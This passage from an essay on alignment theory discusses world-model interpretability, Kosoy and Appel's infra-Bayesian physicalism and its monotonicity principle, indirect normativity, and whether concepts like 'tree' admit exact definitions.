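*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes the most hopeful case for learned concepts. Its author argues that people don't need to understand a system's plans or goals if they can read its world model. They could keep the world model, discard everything else, and train a new decision-making part whose goal refers to the right variables, which would solve the pointers problem for that system. Because many parts of a system need to use its world model, the system should store its concepts in a consistent format, and anyone who worked out that format could read them all at once.

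The essay also gives evidence against this picture. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then described the tower as though it stood in Rome, but didn't mention it when the subject was Rome. Similarly, edits to facts about cheese didn't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. The essay predicts that more capable systems will have more unified world models. That is possible, but these edits don't support it.

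*The Plan − 2023 Version* raises a more basic difficulty. Researchers usually decide in advance that concepts are stored in neurons, directions in the activations or components of the weights. These units often respond to several unrelated things, which Wentworth takes as a sign that they are the wrong units. He considers finding the right ones a central question for a theory of abstraction. The parasite features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found support his worry, because changing such a feature alters a network's output as predicted even though the network doesn't rely on it.

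People also need a precise form of the human concept to compare with whatever they find. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that the network may contain a matching concept that is very fuzzy.

Careful testing may be enough to identify one concept in one network without a general theory. Researchers could find a candidate representation of "tree" and test it on dormant oaks, painted oaks and photographs of oaks. But such tests can miss the cases that a powerful optimiser would find, as the inspector's tests of the cheap sensor did. Guaranteeing that the candidate still means "tree" in untested cases would require a theory, and the value of that guarantee depends on how hard the system will optimise.

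### Goals about computations

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to choose an ontology that no discovery in physics can overturn. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an agent's loss, the number it tries to make small, depends on which computations the universe runs and what results they give. Physical objects affect the loss only through the computations they carry out.

The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy described in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. An embedded agent always faces this problem because it is smaller than its world. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the policy with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

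A computational universe γ is a list that gives an output for every program under consideration. One list might give 63 for 7 × 9 and another 42. Let α be the set of lists compatible with a given state of the physical world. A program is running if all the lists in α give it the same output. If α contains lists with different answers to 7 × 9, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out or arranged 63 stones in a 7-by-9 grid. The agent's loss is a function L(γ, α).

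Theories of physics don't come with lists of the programs they run. Kosoy and Appel derive this information from the agent's joint beliefs about physics and program outputs, using a function they call the bridge transform. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and the agent has no idea which. A lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by

min(0.9, 0.2) + min(0.1, 0.8) = 0.3

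In the overlapping share of cases, the lamp could behave the same way whatever the program's output, so the bridge transform allows a probability of at most 0.3 that the program isn't running. If the lamp lit with the same probability whatever the output, the program might not be running at all. The method depends on the agent being unsure of the output. If the agent were certain that 2 + 2 = 4, every physical state would be compatible only with that answer, so the sum would count as running everywhere.

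This gives a neat answer to an ontological crisis. An agent that replaces atoms with quantum fields has to work out again which programs are running, but L takes the same inputs as before. Kosoy and Appel also prove that if the details a finer theory adds depend on program outputs only through the coarser theory's states, the agent's beliefs about which programs are running don't change. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 revision of the theory, points out another advantage. These agents' losses all take the same inputs, so it is easy to define what it means for two of them to share a goal. How to define a shared goal was one of the questions that led Wentworth to study abstraction.

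Someone still has to write the loss function. For an agent that wants diamonds, Kosoy and Appel suggest referring to simulations of the physics that defines "diamond". They work out a similar case for gliders, which are moving patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is easy to define because the rules are known and exact. Nobody has a program that defines "tree", and if someone wrote one based on classical atoms, a quantum universe might never run the relevant computations exactly. Kosoy writes in a comment that, according to the theory, computations are the correct ontology, and there are separate tricks for translating other ontologies into it. The agent can therefore state its goal in stable terms, but the gardener still has to translate "oak" into them.

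She may also reject the theory's premise that an exact simulation of her oak is equivalent to the oak, apart from its effects on other computations. That view is plausible for minds, but she wanted a physical tree by the gate.

### The monotonicity principle

The original version of the theory has a further cost. An agent's loss can never rise because the universe runs more programs. For an agent that cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and a green room, this means

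L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both)

The agent can't consider the red room worse than nothing. For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself never does any harm. For an unselfish agent, no world can be worse than an empty one. Kosoy and Appel call this odd, since people can easily imagine worlds whose existence would be worse than nothing. One of their suggestions is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, and another is to accept the principle.

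The monotonicity principle arises because an infra-Bayesian agent can learn that a program is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look at matter might always reveal it. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* describes an agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent plans for the worst case, so it acts as if countless identical tortures were already happening unseen inside quarks. If extra copies of an experience count less and less, one more torture adds little. The agent doesn't assume there are hidden ice creams, because those would make the world better, so it judges the ice cream worth the extra torture.

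Kosoy replied that the conclusion requires the assumption that anything might be running somewhere. She and Appel adopted this assumption because it makes the theory behave well when an agent refines its ontology. She said that nobody yet knows whether it is necessary. The theory's most disturbing consequence depends on the same assumption that helps it handle ontological change.

The 2025 revision removes the monotonicity principle by keeping only the possibilities in which as few programs run as the agent's beliefs allow. An agent can then conclude that a program isn't running, and its loss can treat some computations as bad. But learning can now add possibilities as well as remove them. For example, if a universe has one physical state and a program has two possible outputs, an agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running. If it becomes certain that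 the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running, which it had ruled out. The revision also lacks a learning theory, so there is no proof that such an agent would do well by learning from experience.

### What a person would conclude after reflection

A definition of values can also refer to the person who holds them, without listing what she cares about. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which he proposed in 2004, is roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Paul Christiano's indirect normativity is a more mathematical proposal, in which a precise model of a person's brain reflects in simulated surroundings, with a vast amount of time and computing power, and then writes down a utility function. An agent adopts whatever function the model would write. The agent has to estimate the result but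 doesn't have to run the simulation.

This approach is attractive because a designer needs to specify only a person, who can then work out what "tree" and "healthy" should mean and correct her own mistakes. *The Plan − 2023 Version* gives the example of someone who says for years that he loves something that makes him miserable. A machine trained on his approval would provide more of it, but with enough reflection he might notice his mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also becomes less pressing, because the simulation has to reproduce what the person would say, and nobody needs to separate her goals from her errors beforehand.

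Specifying the person is hard. Suppose a designer defines a woman's brain as the simplest program that fits everything she has typed. If she types 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 50 years, she produces about 350 million words. Even at 10 bits a word, that is only 3.5 billion bits, while a human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Many programs could match her typing and still reach different conclusions after a thousand simulated years. A brain scan would provide far more data, but the designer would have to decide, as with the bacterium and its daughter, which molecules matter and how much error is acceptable in a copy.

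This is a smaller version of the abstraction problem. It concerns only brains, which scientists can examine in detail, and ordinary neuroscience might discover which features of a brain affect its conclusions without a theory that also covers trees and markets. The conditions for reflection are harder to specify. A designer has to say which changes count as learning and which count as damage or manipulation. The phrase "more the people they wished to be" is hardly easier to define than "healthy".

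The utility function that the woman finally writes also needs an input. If she writes it in terms of trees, the agent needs a map from her concept to its own. If she writes it in terms of physics, she has to solve the pointers problem first, although she has far more time for it than anyone alive. The indirect definition thus leaves the theory of abstraction to her. This is an advantage if the designer has specified her correctly, because the designer no longer needs to find the theory.

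*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests a version that needs no brain scan. A trained system's world model may contain a concept of the process by which people do moral philosophy, even if it has no complete concept of human values. People could point the system at that process and ask for help completing it. To do so, they would have to find the concept inside the network, which involves all the difficulties of retargeting the search.

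### Crabs, computation and local definitions

Some concepts may have no exact definition. Several groups of crustaceans independently evolved the shape of a crab, so a definition by shape and a definition by ancestry pick out different animals. A biologist can use either, depending on the question. If "tree" and "agent" are like "crab", it may be better to use many definitions, each for a particular purpose, than to search for one that holds everywhere. Exact laws at a lower level also don't guarantee a neat theory at a higher level. Known physics governs how proteins fold, but the breakthrough in predicting their shapes came from AlphaFold, a neural network.

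Alex Altair is more optimistic. In *Agent foundations*, he compares the field to the study of computation. Alan Turing worked out what machines can compute in 1936, before anyone had built a modern computer, and his theory applies whatever a computer is made of. One critic answered that computation may be a rare exception, and that people remember the intuitive ideas that turned out to have elegant definitions and forget the ones that didn't. The critic also thought that researchers should test their definitions on humans and existing AI systems, because a theorem can be correct but useless. For example, an algorithm whose running time grows slowly in theory may be too slow for any real input.

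A defender replied by citing other concepts that came largely from thinking, including instantaneous velocity and information theory. The defender also argued that most experiments fail too, so a method that often fails can be worthwhile if its successes are important enough. The critic answered that these ideas lasted because people tested them against observations.

Wentworth's example, mutual information, refutes the strongest form of scepticism. But like velocity and computability, it applies to things someone has already specified, so it is weaker evidence about concepts like "tree".

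He also argues that a bad choice of description can make a simple system look complicated. For the 100-cell box, a decision tree that checks cells one at a time to determine whether an odd number are full needs 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints, but a machine that flips a switch at each full cell needs only two states. Wentworth says he used to expect evolved systems to be impossible to understand, and changed his mind when he learned about gene regulation. Mutations can connect almost any regulator to any other, yet the networks in real cells are far from random and contain patterns that biologists can interpret. This is a good reason to keep looking for structure in messy systems, but it doesn't show that every concept has an exact definition.

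Local definitions can be enough when a machine has few options. Suppose the machine in the garden can only turn a tap. The gardener can check that leaf colour is a good measure of health for every amount of water the machine could give, and the 2ε bound then limits how much she can lose. If someone adds a paint sprayer, the check no longer covers every option and the bound fails. A machine with several local definitions also needs a rule for switching between them. Using leaf colour in summer and living cells in winter is sensible for an oak by the gate, but not for one in a heated greenhouse.
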